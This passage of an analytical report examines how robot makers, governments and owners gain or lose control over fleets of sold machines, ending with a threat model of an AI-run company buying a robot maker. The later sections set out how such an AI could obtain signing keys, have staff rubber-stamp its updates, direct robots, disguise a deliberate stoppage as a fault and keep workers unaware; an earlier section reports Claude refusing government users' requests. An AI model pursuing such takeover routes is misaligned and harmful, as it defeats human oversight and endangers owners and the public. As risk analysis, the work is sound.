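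The workshop had less time than the armies. An army can send its unmodified drones to the front while volunteers work on the next version. SPS had a contract to return working trains, and the railway was short of trains until the hackers succeeded. Two months is quick for such work, but it would be a very long time for a hospital whose robots had all stopped. A maker that wanted only a short disruption would have achieved it before the owners' experts had finished.

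Neither case needed many skilled people. A few specialists did the work on the trains, and a volunteer group supplies hundreds of Russian service centres. But the owners had to find the specialists and persuade them to help. SPS could pay them, and the Russian volunteers wanted their side to win.

The people who removed the control also needed a reason that justified the effort and risk. Drone pilots who turned off the broadcast had a better chance of staying alive, while SPS had a valuable contract and its reputation as a workshop that could service modern trains at stake. SPS and Dragon Sector then had to defend themselves in court, a risk that soldiers hardly need to consider. If Newag's lawsuit discouraged other specialists from taking such work, it would protect makers' locks even if Newag lost.

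The cases differ most in how many machines one solution worked on. A single version of the Russian firmware works on every drone of a given model, so the work of writing it is spread over a huge number of machines. The trains had different software versions with different locking conditions, so the hackers had to examine them individually. That was worthwhile because each train cost millions of euros, but nobody would do as much work for one drone.

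### A humanoid whose skills are on the maker's servers

Suppose a small bakery buys a humanoid robot to load trays and clean the floor. The robot can balance and walk with its own computer, but the model that recognises a tray and works out how to pick it up runs on the maker's servers. Then someone takes over the maker, and the bakery no longer trusts the company.

The bakery has the robot, so it can switch it off, open it or hand it to an expert, but it doesn't have the model. Even if an expert broke every lock, the robot could walk around the bakery but not do any of the work. This makes it more like a Starshield terminal than a Mavic. Keeping the robot offline, the soldiers' simplest defence, wouldn't help the bakery either, because the robot would lose its skills at once. While the robot is online, the maker can send it updates, including ones that fix the weakness an expert was relying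 on.

The bakery would therefore need a replacement for the model. Someone would have to adapt a free one, such as Unitree's, to this robot's hands, cameras and joints, find a computer fast enough to run it, and test it until the robot could work safely beside people. That is more work than unlocking a train. It may get easier as free models improve, particularly if the bakery needs the robot for only two or three simple tasks.

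Removing the maker's control takes too much time and money for a single owner. The bakery can't spend two months without help, and it would be foolish to pay specialists more than the price of another robot. A household has even less reason to try. Most owners would probably keep using a robot they distrusted, or put it in a cupboard, which would protect them from it but lose them the money they paid.

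Owners have the best chance of removing a maker's control if many other people own the same model. If a hundred thousand identical humanoids were in use, a few enthusiasts could write replacement software for all of them, as enthusiasts have done for some robot vacuums. Owners could then have a local repair shop install it without needing to understand the software themselves. A maker could prevent this by giving each robot its own keys, so that breaking into one would not give access to the others. Those keys would also protect owners against thieves and hackers, which would give the maker a legitimate reason to use them.

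A firm with fifty robots is in a stronger position than the bakery. It can afford an expert, and it can set a few robots aside for tests while the others work. It also has some bargaining power before it buys and could insist on a copy of the model that runs on its own premises. With that copy it could disconnect the robots and keep them working, although the maker would no longer improve their skills.

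## Governments that limit suppliers' reach

A firm buying fifty robots can bargain with the maker beforehand, but a government can also keep a machine off the market or order its own departments to stop using a supplier. The US government did both in 2026. In March the Pentagon excluded the American AI company Anthropic as a supplier, and in July a regulator barred new models of foreign-made robots from the US market. In both cases officials argued that the supplier, or someone using its connection to the product, could make the product dangerous after delivery.

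### Foreign robots on the Covered List

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC also keeps the Covered List, which names equipment that national security officials consider an unacceptable risk. New models of listed equipment cannot get authorisation. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added "advanced robotic devices" produced in any foreign country, including allied ones.

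Officials convened by the White House made the security judgement, and the law required the FCC to carry it out. The FCC's Covered List used to name particular companies. Allen, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, say it has shifted since December 2025 to covering whole categories of foreign products, which now include drones, routers, robots and power inverters. The drone category includes DJI's products.

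To count as an advanced robotic device, a machine must move over the ground, work at a distance from its human operator, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. It must also have a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote command. The software counts even if it runs on a remote server.

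The definition covers much more than humanoids. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the FCC has confirmed that it includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers. The definition excludes connected vehicles, trains, drones (which have their own listing), underwater vehicles, medical robots and fixed industrial arms. A new version of Unitree's G1 would need special approval, while a robotaxi or a factory arm would not. A talking desk toy like the Eilik is too light to be covered.

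The officials' written determination warns that "malign actors" could use the data robots collect to spy on Americans or "to remotely commandeer the robots". According to K&L Gates, the evidence includes the DJI vacuum incident and the flaws in Unitree's robots. Outsiders found all of these problems, and building robots in America would not prevent similar flaws. The Vision 60, from a Philadelphia company, had one.

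A separate determination on power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, is more explicit about suppliers, warning that weaknesses in the inverters' remote connections "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters". Officials were therefore worried about manufacturers as well as hackers, at least for the grid.

A foreign producer can apply for a Conditional Approval, which only the Pentagon can grant for robots. The applicant must disclose its owners, any foreign government influence, the origin of every component and of the firmware, and who is responsible for software updates. It must also submit a plan and timeline for manufacturing in the United States and report on it every quarter. K&L Gates concludes that the process focuses more on commitments to move production than on a technical security audit. No robot had received an approval when Allen and colleagues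 wrote, shortly after the listing, though the Pentagon had granted 17 for routers in three months.

### Why the update channel stays open

The listing applies only to new models, and it does not affect sales to the federal government. Owners can keep the robots they have, and makers can go on producing, importing and selling models that the FCC had already authorised. The number of foreign robots in American homes could therefore keep growing until the authorised models go out of date.

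Makers can also keep updating the authorised models. A listing would normally stop them from changing the equipment, but the FCC has issued a waiver for certain software and firmware changes, which K&L Gates describes as lasting several years. Hardware changes still need a separate waiver.

Makers are still allowed to send software to their robots, despite the warning that someone could commandeer the robots through their connections, probably because the robots need software fixes. Only Unitree, for example, could supply the firmware that fixed the Bluetooth flaw in its robots. Blocking updates would have protected owners from a malicious update by the maker, which nobody has reported, but left them exposed to attacks that researchers had already demonstrated.

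Blocking updates would also have left the makers' other connections in place, so a vacuum would still take commands from its maker's server. The government could end that only by making owners disconnect their robots and do without the app. The FCC can withhold permission to sell a product much more easily than it can persuade millions of households to give up features they have paid for.

But the waiver gives little protection against a bad update. The FCC's categories of permitted change depend on whether a device still meets its radio limits, so an update could change how a robot behaves without affecting the update's category. A maker could send a delayed fault along with a genuine security repair.

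Governments can restrict updates without banning them. Under Britain's protocol for Yutong buses, updates are installed in a workshop, but owners won't take a robot vacuum to one every month. Chinese carmakers must file their updates with a ministry. The FCC could require makers to submit each robot update to an independent laboratory, which would test it on a few machines before general release. That would catch obvious faults but delay urgent repairs. The FCC's actual proposal, according to K&L Gates, is that makers disclose the hardware and software components of their products. This would help officials understand a new robot, but they would also need to know what each later update added.

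### Where a robot is built and who controls its maker

A robot is exempt from the listing if it counts as a "domestic end product" under American procurement law. To qualify, the maker must manufacture it in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65% of its total component cost, a threshold due to rise in 2029. The exemption depends on the robot's origin, regardless of who owns the maker or holds the signing key.

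A new Roomba model that Picea builds abroad needs approval, and it would need approval even if Amazon had succeeded in buying iRobot. The listing doesn't cover Roombas already in people's homes, even though a Chinese company now owns their maker's servers and update system. The South Korean carmaker Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics, but a robot that Boston Dynamics built in America with enough American parts would be exempt. If someone else bought the company, the buyer would gain control of its updates and the exemption would still apply. The approval process includes questions about ownership, but a domestic producer never has to go through it.

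The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, issued in January 2025, bans the hardware and software that link a car to the outside world, along with software for automated driving, if they come from a supplier that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. A carmaker under Chinese or Russian control cannot avoid the rule by building its connected cars in an American factory. Older software from a Chinese supplier can remain in new cars, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control alters or maintains it after a cut-off date in March 2026.

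Under the timetable set in 2025, the software ban began with model year 2027, so it now applies to new cars, and the hardware ban follows with model year 2030. Like the FCC's listing, the rule does not recall cars already on the road. It was written for passenger vehicles and excludes heavy trucks and buses, so it would not cover a bus like the Yutong that Ruter tested.

The Commerce Department's test is better suited to cases where a maker changes hands. If a Chinese company bought an American carmaker, the rule would cover the cars even if the factory, staff and parts stayed the same. A similar rule for robots would have applied to iRobot's new models because of the sale to Picea. But the test depends on nationality. If an American investor bought an American maker and wanted to misuse its fleet, neither the Commerce rule nor the FCC's listing would apply.

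### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, has used a law that covers American suppliers against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI language models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept a contract that allowed all lawful uses. The company refused. On 3 March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

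The security case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the memo's warning that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. He took this as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. According to the California order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

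Anthropic gives a quite different account of what it can change after delivery, and the California court found that the government had produced no evidence to contradict it. Anthropic says it hands a finished model to the department or to a contractor, and the model doesn't change after that. The company cannot open, alter or shut down the model, or see what the department's staff type into it. It also has no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions, which exist only in the contract. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement model, and the department and the cloud companies that host it run their own tests before it goes into use.

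On these facts, Anthropic cannot disable or direct a model it has delivered. It can change what the department uses only by offering a replacement, which the department can reject. It can also decline to supply the next version. Few robot owners in the earlier cases had as much protection.

Anthropic does influence the model before delivery, partly by training Claude to refuse certain requests. The federal appeals court's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026) notes that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The California order describes one such incident in 2025 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

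### What the judges disagreed about

On 25 September 2026, the appeals court upheld one of the two designations, two to one. The 2018 statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add a function to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, so as to deny or disrupt its function, among other things. Much of the case depended on the word "manipulate".

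Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took it to mean only arranging or controlling something skilfully. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that this reading doesn't require a supplier to have a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so training Claude to refuse some tasks was enough to meet it.

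Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department would need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one through training, so the company would keep its influence even if it could not alter or disable the version already delivered.

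Katsas had suggested another argument at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying that, kill switch aside, the department would still be worried because "the model is unpredictable". This worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier of such models. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. Unpredictability therefore can't explain why the department excluded Anthropic and kept its competitors. Anthropic's refusal of the contract term explains it better, and the majority relied on that refusal when it rejected the company's free-speech claim.

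Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law targeted subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority has a point that a well-meaning supplier can harm a customer as much as a hostile one, for instance if its system refuses an order in combat. But almost every software company limits how customers may use its products and controls what goes into the next version. If that is enough to make a supplier a security risk, the definition hardly distinguishes dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones, and the Secretary decides whom to exclude. Henderson's reading avoids this problem but leaves the department to deal with honest, unwelcome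 restrictions through ordinary contracting. It could do that by buying from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with.

A month earlier, on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California had set aside the other designation. It rested on an older statute, whose narrower definition requires a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet this definition. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that definition, so the two rulings are compatible on this point.

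The two rulings conflict on the government's motive. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, while the appeals court found that they had excluded it for refusing a contract term. Lin's order gives some reasons to doubt that the department feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The appeals court reviewed the decision under a different statute and gave the department more deference on national security.

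The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history, records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

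### From AI models to robots

The Anthropic case concerns AI models on government computer systems, not robots, and neither court considered whether a maker could take control of a machine in the field. Some of the reasoning still applies to robots.

The majority's most useful point is about new versions. The department had its own copy of Claude, which Anthropic could not reach, and the department tested each replacement. That is close to the best arrangement a robot owner could hope for, but the owner still depends on the supplier for improvements. This dependence matters more the faster the old version becomes useless. A bus can run for years on its original software, but an AI model falls behind its competitors within months, so the owner of a humanoid whose skills come from such a model may not be able to refuse the next version for long.

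The statute may also cover robots directly. It applies to information technology that federal agencies buy, which could include a robot's computers and software, and its words "any person" include American companies. Boston Dynamics reserves the right to disable a Spot that a customer uses as a weapon. On the majority's reading, that right might make the company a supply-chain risk if it sold Spots to the Pentagon, because it would be able and willing to deny the robot's function. A maker that wanted military customers would then have a reason to give up such powers. Giving them up would limit what a later owner of the company could do to those robots, but it would also remove a limit on what the military could do with them.

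The Pentagon can use this power to exclude a supplier from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but the designation doesn't protect a warehouse or a hospital. The statute also doesn't let the government control the supplier's connection to anyone else's machines.

The Pentagon dealt with products already in use more firmly than the FCC did, because it was the customer and could order its own staff to remove them. But it wanted Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months during the changeover. Anthropic called this contradictory, since the department was relying on a company it had just declared a danger. Anthropic could not alter the models it had already delivered, which made the delay less risky. If a hostile supplier could send updates and commands to a fleet of robots, six months' notice would give it a motive to act and plenty of time to do so. A government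 planning to remove such robots would need to disconnect them first, and to know beforehand which ones could work without a connection.

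## What the cases show about an AI-run company buying a robot maker

None of the eight cases involves an AI-run company, meaning one in which an AI system makes the decisions, whoever formally manages it. But an AI-run company that bought a robot maker would have to use the same connections as the people in these cases, and would face many of the same obstacles.

| Case | Grade of control shown | Who exercised it | Machines reached | What limited it |
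| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John Deere machines looted from Melitopol | Disabling | Probably the dealer that owned them | Between 2 and 27 | The looters still had the machines and could sell them for parts |
| Yutong buses in Oslo | Disabling through an update, in theory | Nobody, though the maker could | None stopped, out of more than 100 | A removable SIM card and a delay on updates |
| Jeep's faulty update | Altering, which disabled some cars by accident | The maker | 24,238 recalled in the US, number stopped unknown | Owners who put off the update, and the maker's own fix |
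| DJI vacuums and Unitree robots | Directing | Outside researchers | Nearly 7,000 vacuums within reach, very few driven | The researchers' restraint, then the makers' repairs |
| The sale of iRobot | Withholding and probably altering became possible | Picea gained the power, with no reported use | Number still connected unknown | Picea's business interests, iRobot's staff and perhaps iRobot Safe |
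| Robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan | Directing as routine, and accidental stoppages | The companies that run the cars | 829 cars in the San Francisco blackout area, at least 100 in Wuhan | People who moved stuck cars, and regulators who control permits |
| DJI drones and Polish trains | Withholding new drones, disabling trains | DJI, and most likely Newag | Drones already sold kept flying; some trains stopped | Owners with physical access and skilled help |
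| US limits on foreign robots and on Claude | None, though officials feared disabling and altering | Nobody | None | For Claude, the customer had its own copy; the robot rule leaves updates open |

Only two of these cases show directing, the highest grade of control. In one, researchers steered a few robots and reported the flaws. In the other, robotaxi companies direct their own cars every day. No buyer in the table turned a maker's robots against their owners, but Picea is the only buyer.

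### How many robots an update would reach

A simple estimate helps to keep claims about a whole fleet in proportion. The number of robots that new software reaches is:

machines sold × share in use × share online × share that installs the update

Each share applies to the robots left by the step before. Suppose a maker has sold a million robots and 80% are still in use. Of those, 70% are online, and 60% of the online robots install the update. With these illustrative figures, the result is:

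1,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 336,000

About a third of the robots sold would run the new software. A stop command that the robots already obey needs no installation, so it could reach all 560,000 that are online. Ending a cloud service that every robot needs could affect all 800,000 in use, including those that connect only occasionally, for instance to renew a licence. Taking a robot offline would not protect it, because it would still lose the service.

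The share of machines that install an update varies greatly between makers. Nearly all the Teslas in the Autopilot recall eventually got the repair, but almost no Yutong buses in Britain install an update until the dealer and the operator agree. Power stations and army bases are more likely than households to keep their robots offline and miss an update, so a controller would probably have the least success where robots could do the most damage.

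Many fleets also have far fewer than a million robots. Bear Robotics (2026), an American maker of delivery and cleaning robots, has shipped more than 16,000 robots and describes its fleet as the most widely deployed of its kind. If the same shares applied, an update would reach about 5,400 of them.

A controller also needs robots that can do the intended task. Suppose one in ten of the 336,000, or 33,600, has a suitable body, is in a useful place and has good enough software. If owners then switch off or disconnect half of the remaining robots each day, the controller has 16,800 after one day and about 260 after a week. The result is very different for spying, because most robots with a camera would be suitable and their owners might notice nothing for years.

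### The argument and its premises

The argument that an AI-run company could gain physical power by buying a robot maker has five premises:

1. An AI-run company can buy the maker.
2. Ownership gives it the signing keys and the servers.
3. The keys and servers reach the fleet.
4. That reach allows it to direct the robots and not only to disable them.
5. Its control lasts long enough to matter.

The full argument holds only if all five are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about 33%. But a company that only wanted to stop many machines at once would not need the fourth to be true, so the case for a large disruption is stronger than the case for a robot workforce.

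### Buying the maker

Picea's purchase of iRobot was quick and cheap, and smaller purchases can be even faster. In June 2026 Bear Robotics signed an agreement to buy Kinisi Robotics, which makes a humanoid robot and has its engineers in Bristol, and expected to complete the deal within days. Neither buyer is known to be AI-run, but an AI system running a company could plausibly choose the target and work out the price while the formal managers signed the documents.

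A giant maker is much harder to buy, as the failed merger of Tesla and SpaceX shows. Elon Musk is chief executive of both. SpaceX had merged with his AI company, xAI, earlier in 2026, so the deal would have joined an AI developer to a maker of cars and humanoid robots. The combined company would have been worth about $3.5 trillion, and the deal needed the approval of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares (Sriram and Roy, 2026, *Tesla shareholders set to meet as SpaceX merger talks loom*). It would very likely also have needed clearance from the European Union (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk was asked why Tesla and SpaceX are still separate companies*). Tesla might have had to sell its Chinese business, because SpaceX is a contractor to the American military (Сизов, 2026, *Tesla та SpaceX ще не об'єднуються*).

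The merger talks between Tesla and SpaceX ended before a shareholder vote. *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the companies gave up on 7 December because they could not agree on terms. TechSpot's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger after failing to agree on terms* (2026) adds that Tesla dissolved the board committee that had handled the talks. Musk had publicly called the merger a good idea, but his support was not enough to secure a deal. The failure is weak evidence about smaller makers, especially those short of money.

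Regulators might not stop an AI-run buyer either, because they look mainly at competition and foreign control. If an AI system ran an American company through human managers, the company could pass both tests without anyone asking who made its decisions.

The first premise is therefore plausible for small and failing makers and doubtful for the largest. An AI system might also gain control of a maker without buying it, if the maker's managers came to leave their decisions to the system.

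### From shares to signing keys

Owning shares does not by itself allow anyone to sign an update. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive instructs the managers, who instruct the staff who write, test, sign and release the software. An owner with all the shares, like Picea, can replace anyone in this chain who refuses an instruction, but an owner with a fifth of the shares has to win over other shareholders first.

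Musk described this problem on a call with Tesla's shareholders on 22 October 2025. Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla’s robot army* is openly hostile to him but quotes him at length. He was asking for a very large award of shares and worried that he might build an "enormous robot army" and then be ousted. "Do I have at least a strong influence over that robot army?" he asked, adding that he did not mean control. He held about 13% of Tesla at the time and wanted about 25%. He complained that many index funds follow the recommendations of ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise shareholders on how to vote.

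Musk's stake has grown since then. *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) put it at about 22% in October 2026, while Sriram and Roy described it as nearly a fifth in December. Either way, he still needs other shareholders' support.

Musk's worry is well founded, because Tesla's engineers take instructions from whoever is chief executive. If the board dismissed him, his successor would instruct them, and Musk's shares would give him votes but no way to send the robots an update. Musk has also said that he does not want so many votes that shareholders couldn't fire him if he went insane. The power to fire the chief executive would also protect a robot maker if an AI-run company held only a minority of its shares. It would give no protection if the AI-run company owned the whole maker, because it would then choose the directors.

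A hostile order is most likely to fail at the last step, when managers pass it to the staff who release updates, because keyholders can refuse to sign until the company replaces them. An AI-run company could reduce this obstacle by having its AI system write and test the software, since fewer employees would then understand a release well enough to object. Keyholders who had approved a hundred harmless releases prepared by the system would probably sign the next one after a brief look, so their signature would no longer show that a person had judged the software to be safe.

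A buyer of a robot maker does not get keys held outside the company, for example by a fleet manager or an independent body that has to countersign updates. If no outsider holds such keys, a buyer with full ownership and some patience would probably get both the keys and the servers.

### Reaching the robots and directing them

The third premise holds for only some fleets. Tesla's recalls and DJI's vacuums show that a maker can reach nearly all the machines it has online. But Singapore's buses are updated by cable, and soldiers fly their drones offline. A buyer would presumably check whether a maker's robots can be updated remotely before choosing it, so the fleets that are easiest to update are most at risk.

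Directing the robots is harder. A human buyer would need thousands of remote drivers to steer 10,000 humanoids. The most important difference between an AI-run company and a buyer like Picea is that an AI system might do that work itself by running many copies of a model, each controlling one robot. The AI system would need enough computing power and a good connection to every robot. A maker that already runs its robots' AI models on its servers would have much of that in place, but only enough for the number of robots that normally work at the same time.

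A robot's body limits what better control can achieve. Bear Robotics says that Kinisi's AI will let its fleet go beyond moving and cleaning to picking and sorting. Software could help a robot with arms do that, but a delivery robot without arms still couldn't pick anything up. Humanoids have arms, but they have often been less capable than their publicity suggested. Electrek noted in 2025 that people had remotely operated Tesla's Optimus robots at a big Tesla event, and that some of the robots had since failed to deliver popcorn.

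For now, the fourth premise holds for robotaxis and for simple movements by other robots. Nobody in the eight cases made a stranger's humanoid robot do useful manual work.

### Control for an hour or for years

How long control has to last depends on what it is for. Cars that stop across junctions can gridlock a city centre in an hour, while spying becomes more useful the longer it continues. A company that wanted robots to build things for it would need them for years, and they would need electricity, spare parts and repairs throughout.

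The cases suggest that open misuse of sold machines would usually be brief. Jeep owners warned one another within hours, and hackers had the Polish trains running again after about two months. Quiet misuse could last much longer, because owners would not know there was anything to resist. People who worry about hostile robots tend to describe a sudden attack, while sceptics tend to describe how much an AI system would need afterwards, and both could be right.

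### RAND's warning and its safeguards

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI. Its worst cases involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The greatest concern is AGI in robots that move well, have dexterous hands and carry a computer powerful enough to run it.

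The example given is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks. Other driverless vehicles block the highways, and driverless locomotives block the railway. The attack endangers a million people who live or work in the area and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity.

Buying one robot maker would not be enough for this attack, because the robots, cars, drones and locomotives would probably come from several makers, and somebody would also have to get the explosives. Vermeer and colleagues mainly worry about hijackers, such as a hostile state or a rogue AI that exploits a flaw common to many robots.

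The paper lists possible safeguards. Robots would run on narrow AI made for navigation and particular tasks, and no AGI could write or download a robot's control software without direct human authorisation. Robots would ignore wireless signals except from authorised sources, and would install updates only while parked and wired to an authorised charging station. Authorised people could steer a robot away from danger over an encrypted channel. Robots would also have receivers for a safe shutdown, in which a failing machine first avoids people, then critical infrastructure, and then goes somewhere safe to wait for repair.

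Several of these measures would stop a hijacker but not a maker's new owner. The effect of the charging station rule depends on who authorises the stations. If the maker does, a hostile update still gets through. It may also spread faster, because the rule is partly meant to ensure that robots get their updates regularly, and a robot that charges every day could get each one within a day. In the estimate above, the share of robots online and the share installing the update would then both approach 100%, and the update would reach almost 800,000 robots instead of 336,000. If an independent body ran the stations and tried each update on a few robots first, the same rule would give the robots' owners some protection from the maker too.

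Human authorisation has a similar weakness, because the human could be an employee of the AI-run company. The shutdown receiver would help the authorities stop a fleet, provided an update could not switch the receiver off. Anyone who obtained its codes could also easily disable every robot that had one.

Physical limits on a robot work no matter who controls its maker. Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving a robot only the hardware and software its job requires, noting that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They also suggest limiting the speed of household robots and the grip of robots that care for the elderly. No update can remove such limits if they are built into the motors, but the maker can lift them if they are only in the software, as with the movements that Unitree blocks on its consumer robots.

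Customers want humanoids because one machine can do many jobs, but that versatility also makes a hijacked one dangerous. Vermeer and colleagues concede that there are few, if any, ways to broadly restrict robots' abilities without economic harm. They also expect bans to be hard to enforce, since a company can design a robot that complies with the wording of a ban but defeats its purpose.

### The people an AI system would still need

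The sceptical case is that an AI system with a fleet of robots would still depend on human workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI research organisation METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, debate when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

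Lee's doubts are mostly about the physical world. Robot hands are much worse than human ones at tasks such as picking something up without crushing it. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is uneconomic however clever its software is. Even with a good prototype, Lee expects that getting 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots into use will take ten to twenty years. He says much of the knowledge in industries such as chipmaking is in the heads of experienced workers, not in manuals. He also thinks companies will often find it cheaper to have a specialised machine do 99% of a job and a person do the rest. Those people have to be where the work is, including at a mine in Chile.

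Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quite quickly. She expects companies to train AI systems on the skills of experienced chip workers because it would be profitable, and more capable systems to work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Her reply addresses gaps in knowledge better than it addresses wear and tear. A more intelligent system could diagnose a worn motor and perhaps design a better one, but a person or machine would still have to install it.

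Taking over one robot maker could not make AI independent of people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Even if each of the 336,000 robots in the estimate did a full human job, they would replace less than 4% of ten million workers.

But an AI-run company can have physical power without that independence, because it can pay people to repair its robots, as other companies do. Cotra therefore also proposes weaker milestones, such as an AI population that needs only a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee agrees that AI could direct willing workers in this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. Cotra points out that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced or willing people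 could be enough.

Workers can limit an AI-run company only if they know what they are helping with. A mechanic who replaces a robot's battery has no reason to ask who makes the decisions at head office. After an open attack, many workers would presumably stop helping. Lee's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a robot fleet could support an AI system in a long conflict with humanity. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the fleet could cause a short disruption, or that a company could keep its workers' help by continuing to pay them and hiding what it is doing.

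### Why buy a fleet that one could hack?

An AI system that could run a company might also be able to break into a robot maker's servers, which would cost less than buying the company and require nobody's approval. The cases give this objection considerable support, since one customer with an AI coding assistant gained command of thousands of DJI vacuums. A hacker who found a flaw in a widely used component could also reach several makers' robots at once, while buying one maker gives command of only that maker's robots.

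A hacker can easily lose access because a maker can repair its servers within days, but no security team will lock out the company's own management for long. A new owner can also get help from the maker's engineers and test an update on the maker's own machines, while a hacker would have to work from outside, unnoticed.

Buying a robot maker takes weeks or years, costs money and leaves a public record. If the robots later misbehaved, investigators would know whose company had signed the update. An AI system would probably do better to hack if it wanted to act once and without warning, but it would have more reason to buy if it wanted to prepare for months or watch people for years.

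Hacking and buying a maker also call for different defences. Better security would make hacking harder but wouldn't stop a buyer, so buying could become more attractive. Stricter government screening of purchases alone could make hacking more attractive. A company could also combine the two methods by buying a supplier, as the history of Unitree's Go1 suggests. The objection shows that buying a maker is only one way to gain control of a fleet, which is a reason to protect robots against both methods.

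### After the first hostile use

Another objection is that a hostile controller could use a fleet only once. Vermeer and colleagues expect that a large attack would leave trust in robots "shattered" and that restoring it would take a massive effort. Owners would switch off their machines and governments would order disconnections, so the controller would lose both the fleet and the company's business. This would strongly deter a company that wants to keep selling robots.

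The prospect of harm to the robot maker does not deter a controller who needs to use the robots only once. Someone who wanted to stop a city's traffic during a crisis might not care what happened to the maker afterwards. A controller could also hold back the attack and bargain by threatening it.

People might also fail to recognise the first hostile use. Nobody has published the cause of the Wuhan stoppage or of the Porsche failures in Russia, and both could have been ordinary faults. After a deliberate stoppage, a maker could blame a faulty update, apologise and issue a fix, as an honest company would after a real fault. Owners would probably accept that explanation once, and perhaps twice. Outside investigators could distinguish a deliberate stoppage from a fault only if they had the maker's server records and the software.

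Owners who no longer trust a maker may still need its machines. Ukraine was ordering thousands of DJI drones four years after the company stopped doing business there. A hospital that had replaced its porters with robots could not quickly rehire the porters. Vermeer and colleagues argue that if robots have taken over the work, there may be too few trained people to restore services after an attack. Distrust would therefore end a controller's power much more slowly where owners had no alternative to the robots.

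### New robots that the company keeps

A robot maker's factory may be worth more to an AI-run company than the robots the maker has already sold. The company could keep new robots for itself, as robotaxi operators do with their cars. No customer could then refuse an update, disconnect a robot or put it in storage. The company could also choose the robots' hands, computers and place of work to suit the task.

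Some makers and their owners already plan to use their own robots. *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Boston Dynamics expects to start making humanoids on a large scale and that its owner, Hyundai, is supposed to use them for industrial work. CNN's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) reports Musk's claim that Tesla will build millions of Optimus robots in the coming years. If Tesla built that many and kept one in ten, it would have hundreds of thousands of robots that no outside owner could switch off.

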